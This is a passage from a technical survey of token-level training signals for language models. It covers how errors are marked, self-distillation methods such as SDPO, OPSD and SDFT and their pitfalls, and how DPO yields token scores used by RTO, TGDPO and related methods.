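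Only criteria that the judge considers met produce token rewards. If a response fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, the method can't penalise any token for the omission. It can penalise tokens when a criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight.

### How well people and models find errors

All these methods depend on the marks being in roughly the right place. The available measurements use different units and standards, so they aren't directly comparable.

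| Who marks | What they mark | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Irrelevant or repetitive sub-sentences | A second worker | 83% agreement |
| Crowd worker | Sentences with factual errors | A second worker | 92% agreement |
| Wu and colleagues' relevance model | Sub-sentences | Workers' marks | 69.6% accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues' factual model | Sentences | Workers' marks | 77.8% accuracy |
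| TLCR's classifier | Tokens | GPT-4's edits | 81.4% accuracy |

People agree fairly well on which part of an answer is faulty but not on exactly where the fault starts and ends. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on span boundaries, so they used sub-sentences and sentences instead. Workers marked nearly half of the sub-sentences, so random marks at that rate would agree about 50% of the time, well below the observed 83%. Factual errors are rarer, so more of the 92% agreement on them could be chance. For mathematics, Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a screening test.

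The figure for *TLCR* measures how well the classifier reproduces GPT-4's edits. No person marked the tokens, though the paper treats the figure as evidence of agreement with human preferences.

Models can miss most errors when asked to mark the exact passages that contain them. In *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether models can spot cultural errors, about 40% of the passages Gemma 4 31B marked were not errors (60% precision), and it missed about two thirds of the actual errors (34% recall). Training a student model on such marks would penalize some sound text and leave most of its mistakes unpenalized.

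Results are better when there is one clear mistake to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), several models separately picked the token where an answer went wrong, and they agreed far more often than chance. People accepted most of the majority choices as correct to within three tokens. However, they checked only cases where the models agreed, and approving a suggestion is easier than finding the error independently.

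*CAPO* (2025) uses agreement to make the marks more reliable. A judge model writes several critiques of the same solution, and the method penalises a step's tokens only if all the critiques, or at least half in another version, mark the step as wrong. If four independent critiques each flagged a sound step 20% of the time, all four would flag it only 0.16% of the time. But if each caught a real error 60% of the time, all four would catch it only 13% of the time. Critiques from one model also tend to share mistakes, and Zhang warns that a model judging its own work may consistently overrate it.

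### Whether the marked text caused the failure

Even an accurate mark can be on the wrong token for training. The table shows different kinds of marks applied to the incorrect answer from the section on critics. The last column assumes that an editor changes the answer to "First, 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11".

| Text added | Change in predicted success | Marks on false statements | Marks from the first wrong step on | Marks from the edit |
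|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 + 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| = 7, 7 × 3 = | 0 | 0 | −1 | Mostly −1 |
| 21 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A judge that checks each statement separately accepts "5 + 2 = 7" and "7 × 3 = 21" because the arithmetic is correct, so it marks only the final answer as wrong. *CAPO* can have this problem because it is designed to rate each step's correctness, not its expected consequences. Whether it penalises the real mistake depends on whether the judge counts adding first as an error.

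Edits have the opposite problem. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a response lists iron instead of aluminium among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The editor replaces the word, then has to rewrite a later sentence about the uses of iron. The reward model learns to penalise that sentence too, although it only followed from the earlier mistake.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, rewards the steps before it and penalises everything from there on, so that sound openings such as "First," aren't penalised. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a reason not to judge later steps separately. They inherit the error, so it isn't clear what it would mean for them to be correct. Its labels assume that a solution never recovers from an error, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. *Know When to Stop*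 (2026) objects that a single boundary between correct and incorrect steps can't describe a solution whose answer changes several times. It tracks the model's intermediate answers instead, which also removes the need for an outside judge.

A critic can react to an incorrect token without having identified what caused the failure. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a critic that gives a reading for each token but learns only from rewards for whole responses. Its readings contained information about which positions were wrong and changed when the researchers corrupted a single token in a correct solution. The paper notes that one wrong answer token is enough to show that a response has failed, so a critic can be expected to react to that token regardless of what led to it. It also warns that the student's improvement may come partly from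 other effects of the critic, such as the scale of the gradients.

A more direct test would change only the marked text, let the student finish the response many times, and count how often it succeeds. If replacing "5 + 2" raises the success rate but replacing "21" only corrects the last line, the first mark is the one to train on. The random-placement test by Cao and colleagues is weaker because marks on symptoms of an error could also beat marks on random words.

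## Turning written feedback into token-level targets

A mark shows where a response went wrong, but a comment such as "multiply before adding" also explains what to do instead. Training methods have often discarded much of that information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from training on complete critiques to reducing a judgement to a single preference score. Comments are difficult to turn into token-level targets because they contain no probabilities for the student's tokens. In January 2026, three papers proposed nearly the same solution, which is to show the comment to a copy of the student and use that copy's probabilities as the target.

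In self-distillation, the same model serves as student and teacher. The teacher's only advantage is privileged information, such as an error message or a solution, that the student won't have when deployed.

### How a model re-scores its own response

Training follows the steps of on-policy distillation, except that the teacher's prompt contains feedback f as well as the problem. This feedback, which the student never sees, can be a comment or error message about the student's response, or a solution from a dataset. The prompt ends with an instruction to solve the problem, but the teacher only scores the student's original response.

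In the version for error messages, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the basic loss is

Σₜ KL(S(· | sₜ) ‖ S(· | f, sₜ))

The second distribution stays fixed during the update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. For a sampled token, the coefficient is the log ratio from ordinary on-policy distillation:

cₜ = log [S(yₜ | f, sₜ) / S(yₜ | sₜ)]

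Suppose the student opens its answer to 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2", which it does 60% of the time. If reading "multiply before adding" lowers that probability to 5%, the opening gets a score of −2.48, the same as from the stronger teacher in the earlier example. The comment doesn't contain the answer or a replacement token, but the model can derive both from it because it can follow instructions.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) shows this with a real response from Qwen3-8B. The model had written a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With the feedback in the prompt, the model's predictions differed from its earlier answer mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

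The other two methods are On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues), and Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026).

| | SDPO | OPSD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees | Error messages, or a successful attempt by the student | A reference solution | An expert's demonstration |
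| Teacher's weights | Follow the student slowly | Frozen at the start | Follow the student slowly |
| Loss used in practice | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL, with a cap | Forward KL |
| Main baselines | GRPO | SFT and GRPO | SFT |

### SDPO and error messages

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail, because their rewards are equal, but SDPO can still learn from the error messages. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the feedback named the error and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, which reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Training used half of the tests for these problems, and the final evaluation used all of them. The comparison with GRPO is fair, but the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which solved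 40.5%, isn't, because Claude wasn't trained on these problems in this way.

The next table shows how the results depended on what the teacher saw.

| Teacher's extra information | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the response being scored | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original response made it more likely to repeat that response, so the usual prompt omits it. In another test, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's scores over each response, giving every token the same coefficient. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, so part of SDPO's advantage comes from the content of the feedback rather than from assigning credit to the right tokens.

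When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, SDPO uses successful attempts as hints for failed ones. On four science subjects and a tool-use task, with two models, it averaged about 70% after five hours of training, compared with about 67% for GRPO. Nearly all of that lead came from chemistry, without which SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models.

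SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its lead over GRPO grew with larger Qwen3 models. Even a large model doesn't always benefit from feedback, though. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model to KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The success rate was 26.3% when the teacher saw execution feedback and 30.4% when it saw only the prompt, and the prompt-only teacher did better in all three runs. The paper suggests that feedback may be redundant where the task already gives a detailed numerical reward.

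### OPSD and worked solutions

Zhao and colleagues used mathematics problems with reference solutions. The student wrote at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
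| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

SFT on the same solutions lowered accuracy because they were concise and the students learned to reason less. OPSD got a useful training signal from them, but its lead over GRPO is convincing only for the smallest model. For the other two models, the lead is below one point, and Zhao and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for both methods. On AIME 2025, the smallest model scored 43.9% after 50 steps and 41.1% after 100.

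The saving in tokens also overstates the saving in computation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation, cites an equal-budget comparison in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2. OPSD's practical advantage is that it needs fewer steps.

### SDFT and demonstrations

SDFT is for developers who have good examples but no way to score new answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. In tool use, the model solved 42% of examples unaided and 100% when it saw the demonstration, which contains the answer. The model with the demonstration serves as the teacher, and it stayed closer to the original model than a student trained by SFT did (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). SDFT can therefore teach the new behaviour with less change to the model's other behaviour.

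On the chemistry questions, SDFT beat SFT by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion-parameter model, but it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
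| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article while answering | 91% | 100% |

SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. Its students also learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text", although they were given no text to refer to. This is a small example of the larger problem discussed below. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed these phrases.

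When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT and lost them with SFT. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. A hint changes the student's reasoning at only a few points, while SFT trains the student to follow the whole demonstration, which displaces older correct paths that conflict with it. It is unsettled whether self-distillation also causes less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests of other abilities, the average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Robert and Qader cite another study in which SDPO led to more forgetting and eventual collapse when several tasks were learned in sequence.

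### Comments from a separate critic

In critique distillation, a second model, the critic, writes comments, and the student model turns them into token scores. The critic can be a service that returns only text, and it can use a different tokenizer from the student's. In principle, it can also be weaker than the student, because identifying a mistake may be easier than writing a good answer.

The evidence for weaker critics is mostly indirect. A Python interpreter can't write a program, yet its error messages helped Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to individual problems that the model almost never solved. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. The teacher usually couldn't solve these problems at the start, even with feedback, so useful guidance doesn't require the ability to finish the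 task. However, an interpreter is right about the error it reports, while a weak critic may object to a sound step, and the student's model could then follow the bad advice.

The form of the critique matters too. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. This method beat OPSD with a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly at the mistakes, whereas a reference solution changed them throughout the response.

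Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, try to separate the critic's advice from the teacher's habits. They compare the teacher's probability for a token without the critique, p, and with it, p′. The score is

d = (p′ − p) / (1 − p) if the probability rises

d = (p′ − p) / p if it falls

Suppose the critique raises the teacher's probability for the right token from 95% to 98% and for a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. A log ratio gives the wrong token the higher score (0.18 against 0.03) because its relative increase is larger. With d, which here is the increase divided by the largest increase possible, the right token scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.002. The target multiplies the student's probabilities by exp(βd), where β sets the strength, so a critique that doesn't change the teacher's probabilities leaves the student's unchanged.

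The method also trains on responses that the teacher writes after reading the critique. If the critique recommends a different approach, most of its advice doesn't apply to the student's original response, so re-scoring that response would make little use of the advice. Moeini and colleagues report that their method outperforms SDPO on knowledge and agent benchmarks. They designed it for capable judges, so it is still unclear how weak a critic can be and still help.

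### Shorter reasoning and lower accuracy

The most serious evidence against self-distillation comes from models that reason at length before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) trained five such models with reference solutions as the privileged information. The table shows average accuracy on the same three competitions as above, with 16 attempts per problem.

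| Model | Before | After OPSD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −0.8 |

Zhao and colleagues had improved some of the same models, but their student models generated text with thinking mode off during training. When Kaur and colleagues also turned it off, Qwen3-4B's score stayed level at 59.0%, so training no longer harmed the model but didn't reproduce the earlier improvement. The two teams also used different losses, and Kaur and colleagues did not use benchmark scores to choose the best checkpoint.

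A control experiment shows that the teacher's privileged information is a cause of the student's decline. The 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its teacher, Qwen3-8B, couldn't see the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher could. Both runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so short responses can't fully explain the decline.

With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at test time, the trained models did as well as before or better. The harm appeared with limits above 32,000, where their responses were shorter than the original models' and they lost the usual benefit of extra reasoning. The teachers also wrote short responses when they had the solution, but having it kept them accurate. The students learned to write short responses without having the solution.

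### Confidence the student can't justify

When teacher and student share the same weights, the score log [S(a | f, s) / S(a | s)] is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the feedback, which measures how much more likely the token becomes when f is added to the context. A token can score well because it is good reasoning, or just because the solution makes it predictable.

Suppose the student has correctly written "2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11" and continues with "Let me check" 20% of the time. A teacher given the answer 11 might assign those words a probability of 2%, because there is little need to check a known answer, and they would then score −2.30. The same thing happens on many problems, so the student learns to check less often, including when its answer is wrong.

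Kaur and colleagues found such penalties in real responses. A teacher given the solution scored "but" at −12.70 in a response that later reached the right answer. In another response, which ended in a wrong answer, it penalised both words of "But wait", although the student needed to reconsider. They also counted forks, positions where no token has a probability above 25%. With the full solution in the prompt, the median share of forks in Qwen3-4B's reasoning fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%.

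These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge. Adjusted for length, the trained models' use of backtracking words fell only slightly, from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. The larger effect may be on choices that no particular word signals.

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier. Robert and Qader describe a driving system whose teacher saw the exact layout of the road while its student had only a camera. Imitation worked because the student could recover the layout from the image, but it fails when the teacher acts on something the student can't infer. They therefore propose that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when it is used. The rule is less clear-cut for mathematics, where a problem always determines its answer in principle, so the test is whether this particular student can work out the answer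 with the reasoning it has left.

### Strong signals on unimportant tokens

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined where the self-distillation signal falls in code. The token on which teacher and student disagreed most was unrelated to the program's logic in 45% to 71% of cases, for example because it was part of a comment or a function description. That token was judged to be the cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

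The scores can still be useful. When the teacher continued freely from the point of greatest disagreement, it produced a correct program in 13.3% of cases. When the student continued after only that one token was replaced with the teacher's preferred token, it did so in 9.9%. A comment doesn't run, but the code that follows it usually does what it describes, so changing the comment can change the program. The paper suggests that SDPO beats GRPO more by steering what comes next than by correcting faulty tokens. This agrees with the finding that SDPO kept part of its lead even when every token in a response had the same score.

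### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studied the common setup in which the teacher sees one of the student's own correct responses. Robert and Qader report that Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

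Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, A and B, and the student's correct responses use A 80% of the time, so most of the examples shown to the teacher also use A. If the teacher chooses A 95% of the time after an example of A and 40% of the time after an example of B, the student that best matches it under reverse KL uses A about 91% of the time. Ideal reinforcement learning would keep the ratio at 80 to 20, because both methods earn the same reward. If the teacher follows the student, the next round's examples favor A even more.

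This result seems to conflict with SDFT, which improved the chance of success at every number of attempts up to 128. The source of the examples may explain the difference. SDFT's demonstrations came from a dataset, so they could introduce methods the student rarely used, whereas the student's own successes mostly repeat the methods it already uses most often.

Measuring randomness in individual tokens is a poor way to check for this problem. In the same Qwen3-8B experiment, the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than a model trained with GRPO, but its solutions were less diverse. Developers need to measure success over many attempts.

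### Capping and weighting the scores

OPSD's own safeguard is to cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. With forward KL, the loss at one position becomes

Σₐ min(T(a) log [T(a) / S(a)], τ)

where T is the teacher with the solution and τ is the cap. Zhao and colleagues introduced it because words of style had much larger divergences than numbers and operators. Without the cap, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 collapsed within 100 steps. The cap limits how much damage one word can do, but it doesn't distinguish a useless "so" from a valuable "wait". A later version of OPSD leaves words of deliberation out of the loss altogether, as Kaur and colleagues note.

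More selective methods vary the teacher's influence from token to token. Robert and Qader describe DemoPSD, which follows the teacher where the two distributions are close and ignores it where they are far apart. It beat GRPO and SDPO while preserving diversity. Another method adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student keeps several continuations open. Neither method measures whether a token helps to solve the problem, but Armandpour and colleagues' alignment score does. They estimate that training only on the helpful tokens could make the signal 10 to 15 times better. However, calculating the score requires knowing the outcomes of many attempts.

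Any weighting rule should also beat the simple baseline of training on a random subset of tokens. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with a separate 4-billion-parameter teacher and a fixed number of updates. Accuracy was 30.2% with all tokens and 38.4% with a random 80% of them. Some of the gain from a selection rule may therefore come from using fewer tokens, although this experiment did not involve privileged information.

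### Showing the teacher less

Since the trouble starts with what the teacher sees, a developer can withhold part of the solution, but this has had mixed results. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, showing only the final answer did less harm than showing the full solution, but it also gave smaller gains at short lengths. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) found that SDFT performed much worse with final answers alone. Robert and Qader cite a comparison of five kinds of hint, in which students scored 59.5 on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, when the teacher saw the answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps without the working. That experiment used a stronger teacher, so its results may not carry over to self-distillation.

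AR-OPD, another method in their review, mixes two teachers. One sees the first half of the reasoning without the answer, and the other sees everything:

target = T_half + 0.6 × (T_full − T_half)

If the first gives "Let me check" a probability of 15% and the second 2%, the target is 7.2%. For the student that checks 20% of the time, the penalty shrinks from −2.30 to −1.02. The method reduced the use of shortcuts by more than 20%, but it is only a partial remedy, because checking still becomes less common in this example.

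ATESD shows more of the solution when the student stalls during training and less when it learns quickly. It gained 0.95 to 2.33 points across three sizes of Qwen3. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) instead tests each hint before using it. The model continues the task with the hint, and the student then learns to produce, without the hint, only the continuations that improved the outcome. This filters out useless hints, but a successful continuation may still depend on information the student won't have.

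### Updating the teacher

A frozen teacher can't benefit from the student's progress, while one that copies the student at every step has nothing to hold it in place. SDPO's usual compromise is a moving average of the student's weights:

teacher ← 0.99 × teacher + 0.01 × student

Hübotter and colleagues compared the options on LiveCodeBench, taking the best accuracy in the first 90 steps.

| Teacher | Best accuracy |
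|---|---|
| Same weights as the student | 36.1% ± 1.6 |
| Frozen | 48.8% ± 0.7 |
| Moving average | 49.3% ± 0.3 |
| Mixed with the original teacher | 50.6% ± 0.9 |

An unrestrained teacher is clearly risky, since its training eventually diverged. The differences among the other three are close to the margins of error. Robert and Qader describe another option, CGTR, which replaces the teacher only after the student's reward has improved, so that the teacher doesn't copy every temporary drift in the student.

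These rules keep training stable but don't address the teacher's unfair advantage, because an updated teacher still sees the solution. Robert and Qader also warn that collapse can take several hundred steps to appear, so a result after 90 or 100 steps is weak evidence that a method has avoided it.

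## How token-level guidance compares with preference-based training

Token-level guidance gives a signal at every token, while preference-based training only compares finished responses. The two overlap, however, because a model trained with DPO also supplies a score for every token, and several methods use these scores as guidance. The comparison therefore starts with where the scores come from and how far developers can trust them.

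### DPO's token scores

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which adds up the rest of the formula over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving for the reward instead:

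r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

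β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

Each term is a token score. It is positive if training made the token more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training made it less likely.

### Reading the scores as token values

The original derivation treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it one token at a time and find that, for the best policy,

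β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here s′ is the prefix after adding token a, and V* is the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that the policy can achieve from a given prefix. The token score is therefore an advantage.

Suppose the reference model starts its answer to 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2" 60% of the time and with "2 × 3" the other 40%. The first opening always leads to a wrong answer, and the second always leads to a correct one. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.5, the value of the question is 0.5 × log(0.6 + 0.4e²), or about 0.63. The best policy opens with "2 × 3" 83% of the time. Under this policy, that opening scores +0.37 and "5 + 2" scores −0.63. Every later token scores zero because the outcome is already settled. In this ideal case, DPO assigns the whole penalty to the mistaken opening, although the judge only compared finished answers.

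This also resolves the ambiguity in token rewards inferred from preferences. Two sets of token rewards with the same totals, one penalising "5 + 2" and the other penalising "21", lead to the same best policy and so to the same log ratios. The probabilities at each prefix must add up to 1, so the penalty can't be moved to a later token.

However, the result describes a policy that is optimal for the true reward. A real dataset compares only a tiny share of the possible responses, and how closely the learned scores match the true advantages depends on that data. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model, even an untrained one, has the optimal values for some reward function. Being able to read a model's probabilities as values is therefore no evidence that the values are right.

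The researchers' evidence for credit assignment is a set of examples. In one, a 2.8-billion-parameter model scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. The researchers had changed the second summary to give a false salary and describe an entry-level job as a management position. The scores fell at the false words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the inserted errors are wrong in themselves, so the example doesn't test whether the scores can find a harmless-looking step that causes a failure later.

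A token with a negative score may still be good. Averaged over text from the reference model, the token score equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, so DPO tends to lower the probability of those responses as well. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) is a theoretical study of the weaknesses of rewards obtained this way.

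If the scores are useful values, searching for text that DPO makes likely should find better text. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Using five beams raised the win rate of summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped, similar to what happens when a student model exploits a learned reward.

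### Using the scores in PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DPO Meets PPO*, uses DPO to build a token reward and PPO to train on it. The developer first trains a DPO model D from the SFT model R. A fresh student S, also starting from R, then writes responses, and each token earns

β₁ log [D(yₜ | sₜ) / R(yₜ | sₜ)] − β₂ log [S(yₜ | sₜ) / R(yₜ | sₜ)]

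The last token also earns the score of an ordinary reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, R cancels and the token reward is β log(D/S), the same as in on-policy distillation with the DPO model as the teacher. If β₁ is larger, the reward pushes the student past the DPO model, as a λ above 1 did in the method for going beyond a teacher. RTO is therefore distillation from a teacher trained on preference comparisons, plus a response-level reward.

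Zhong and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and trained it on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. SimPO, one of the baselines, is a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference model. The table shows win rates in per cent. The controlled columns correct for response length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, controlled | Arena-Hard |
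|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

RTO beat DPO by 9.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard, using the controlled figures. It beat SimPO by only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a better response-level loss can produce much of the same improvement over DPO on that benchmark.

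An ablation separates where the rewards fall from how much they add up to.

| Where the DPO scores go | Total reward | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | Arena-Hard, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (RTO) | DPO scores and reward model | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| End of each sentence | DPO scores and reward model | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| Last token | DPO scores and reward model | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Every token, with their sum subtracted at the end | Reward model only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

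The last version gives every response the same total reward as the reward model alone, yet it does about as well as RTO. It is a form of potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it easier to find. The gain therefore comes mainly from the timing of the reward rather than from a better judgement of whole responses. But the ablation has no version that spreads the reward evenly across tokens, so we can't tell from it how much depends on which tokens get the credit.

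RTO also matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off.

### DPO variants that treat tokens differently

Other methods keep DPO's loss, and its fixed set of responses, but change how the tokens contribute.

TDPO, from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a forward KL divergence term between the reference model and the student at every position. The loss then depends on both the student's probability for the tokens in each response and how far its whole next-token distribution has moved from the reference model's at each position. In a second version, α sets the strength of this term. TDPO controls how much the student changes, but it does not identify which tokens are good.

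*TIS-DPO* (2024) multiplies each token's log ratio by an importance weight. It trains two contrasting models, π⁺, which favours high-reward tokens, and π⁻, which favours low-reward ones. The weight is

wₜ = k exp(μ × clamp(log [π⁺(yₜ | sₜ) / π⁻(yₜ | sₜ)], L, U))

where the clamp keeps the log ratio between L and U. If π⁺ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and π⁻ gives it 0.1, the log ratio is 1.79. With an upper limit of 1, and k and μ both equal to 1, the weight is 2.72. The idea behind the weights is that ideal training data would have the same expected reward at every position, and reweighting makes the real data behave more like that.

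*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its token weights from a DPO model trained beforehand. If r̂ is that model's score for a token, the token's weight is 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. When α is 0.5, a token with a score of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. The weights are always positive, so training still pushes down the probability of a good token in a rejected response, but less strongly.

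TGDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four settings that Zhu and colleagues tested, but with Llama-3-8B and one of the two reward models, its win rate on MT-Bench was 45.0%, below DPO's 46.3%. TGDPO was also much less sensitive to when training stopped. When training continued until the loss had converged, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

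It is less clear why the method works. Its best run used α = 0.5 and scores from a DPO model with β = 0.01. Under the published formula, a token whose probability had tripled would get a weight of about 1.005, barely different from no weighting. Scores from a much weaker DPO model gave almost the same result. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact scores matter little. A run with shuffled weights would help decide between these explanations. The derivation also has a gap, because it drops a term that differs from pair to pair. Dropping it is harmless for a single pair but changes how much each pair counts when the student trains on all of them.

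T-REG gets token scores from a model's reaction to two prompts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, ask for a better version of the response in one prompt and a worse version in the other, then compare the probabilities of the original tokens:

r̂ = σ(log [P(yₜ | better) / P(yₜ | worse)]) − 0.5

T-REG gives a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 a score of 0.25. An extra term in the loss makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in both the preferred and the rejected response, so it can oppose DPO where a rejected response contains good text. Like self-distillation, T-REG needs no outside expert and depends on the model's ability to tell better text from worse.

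*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, to rate every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted average of these ratings sets the sentence's weight. The loss then pairs the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst sentences of the rejected one and treats each pair as a separate small comparison.

The table shows each method's change in win rate relative to DPO, in percentage points. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for response length, except TGDPO's. The Arena-Hard win rates are uncorrected.

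| Method | Models | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Llama-3-8B (two versions), Qwen2-7B | −3.1 to +2.7 | −3.5 to −1.5 |
| TGDPO | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B | +1.7 to +6.2 | +2.2 to +4.3 |
| T-REG | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Up to +3.8 | Up to +4.4 |
| 2D-DPO | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | +0.4 and +2.4 | +0.9 and +1.1 |
| RTO | Llama-3-8B | +9.6 | +7.6 |

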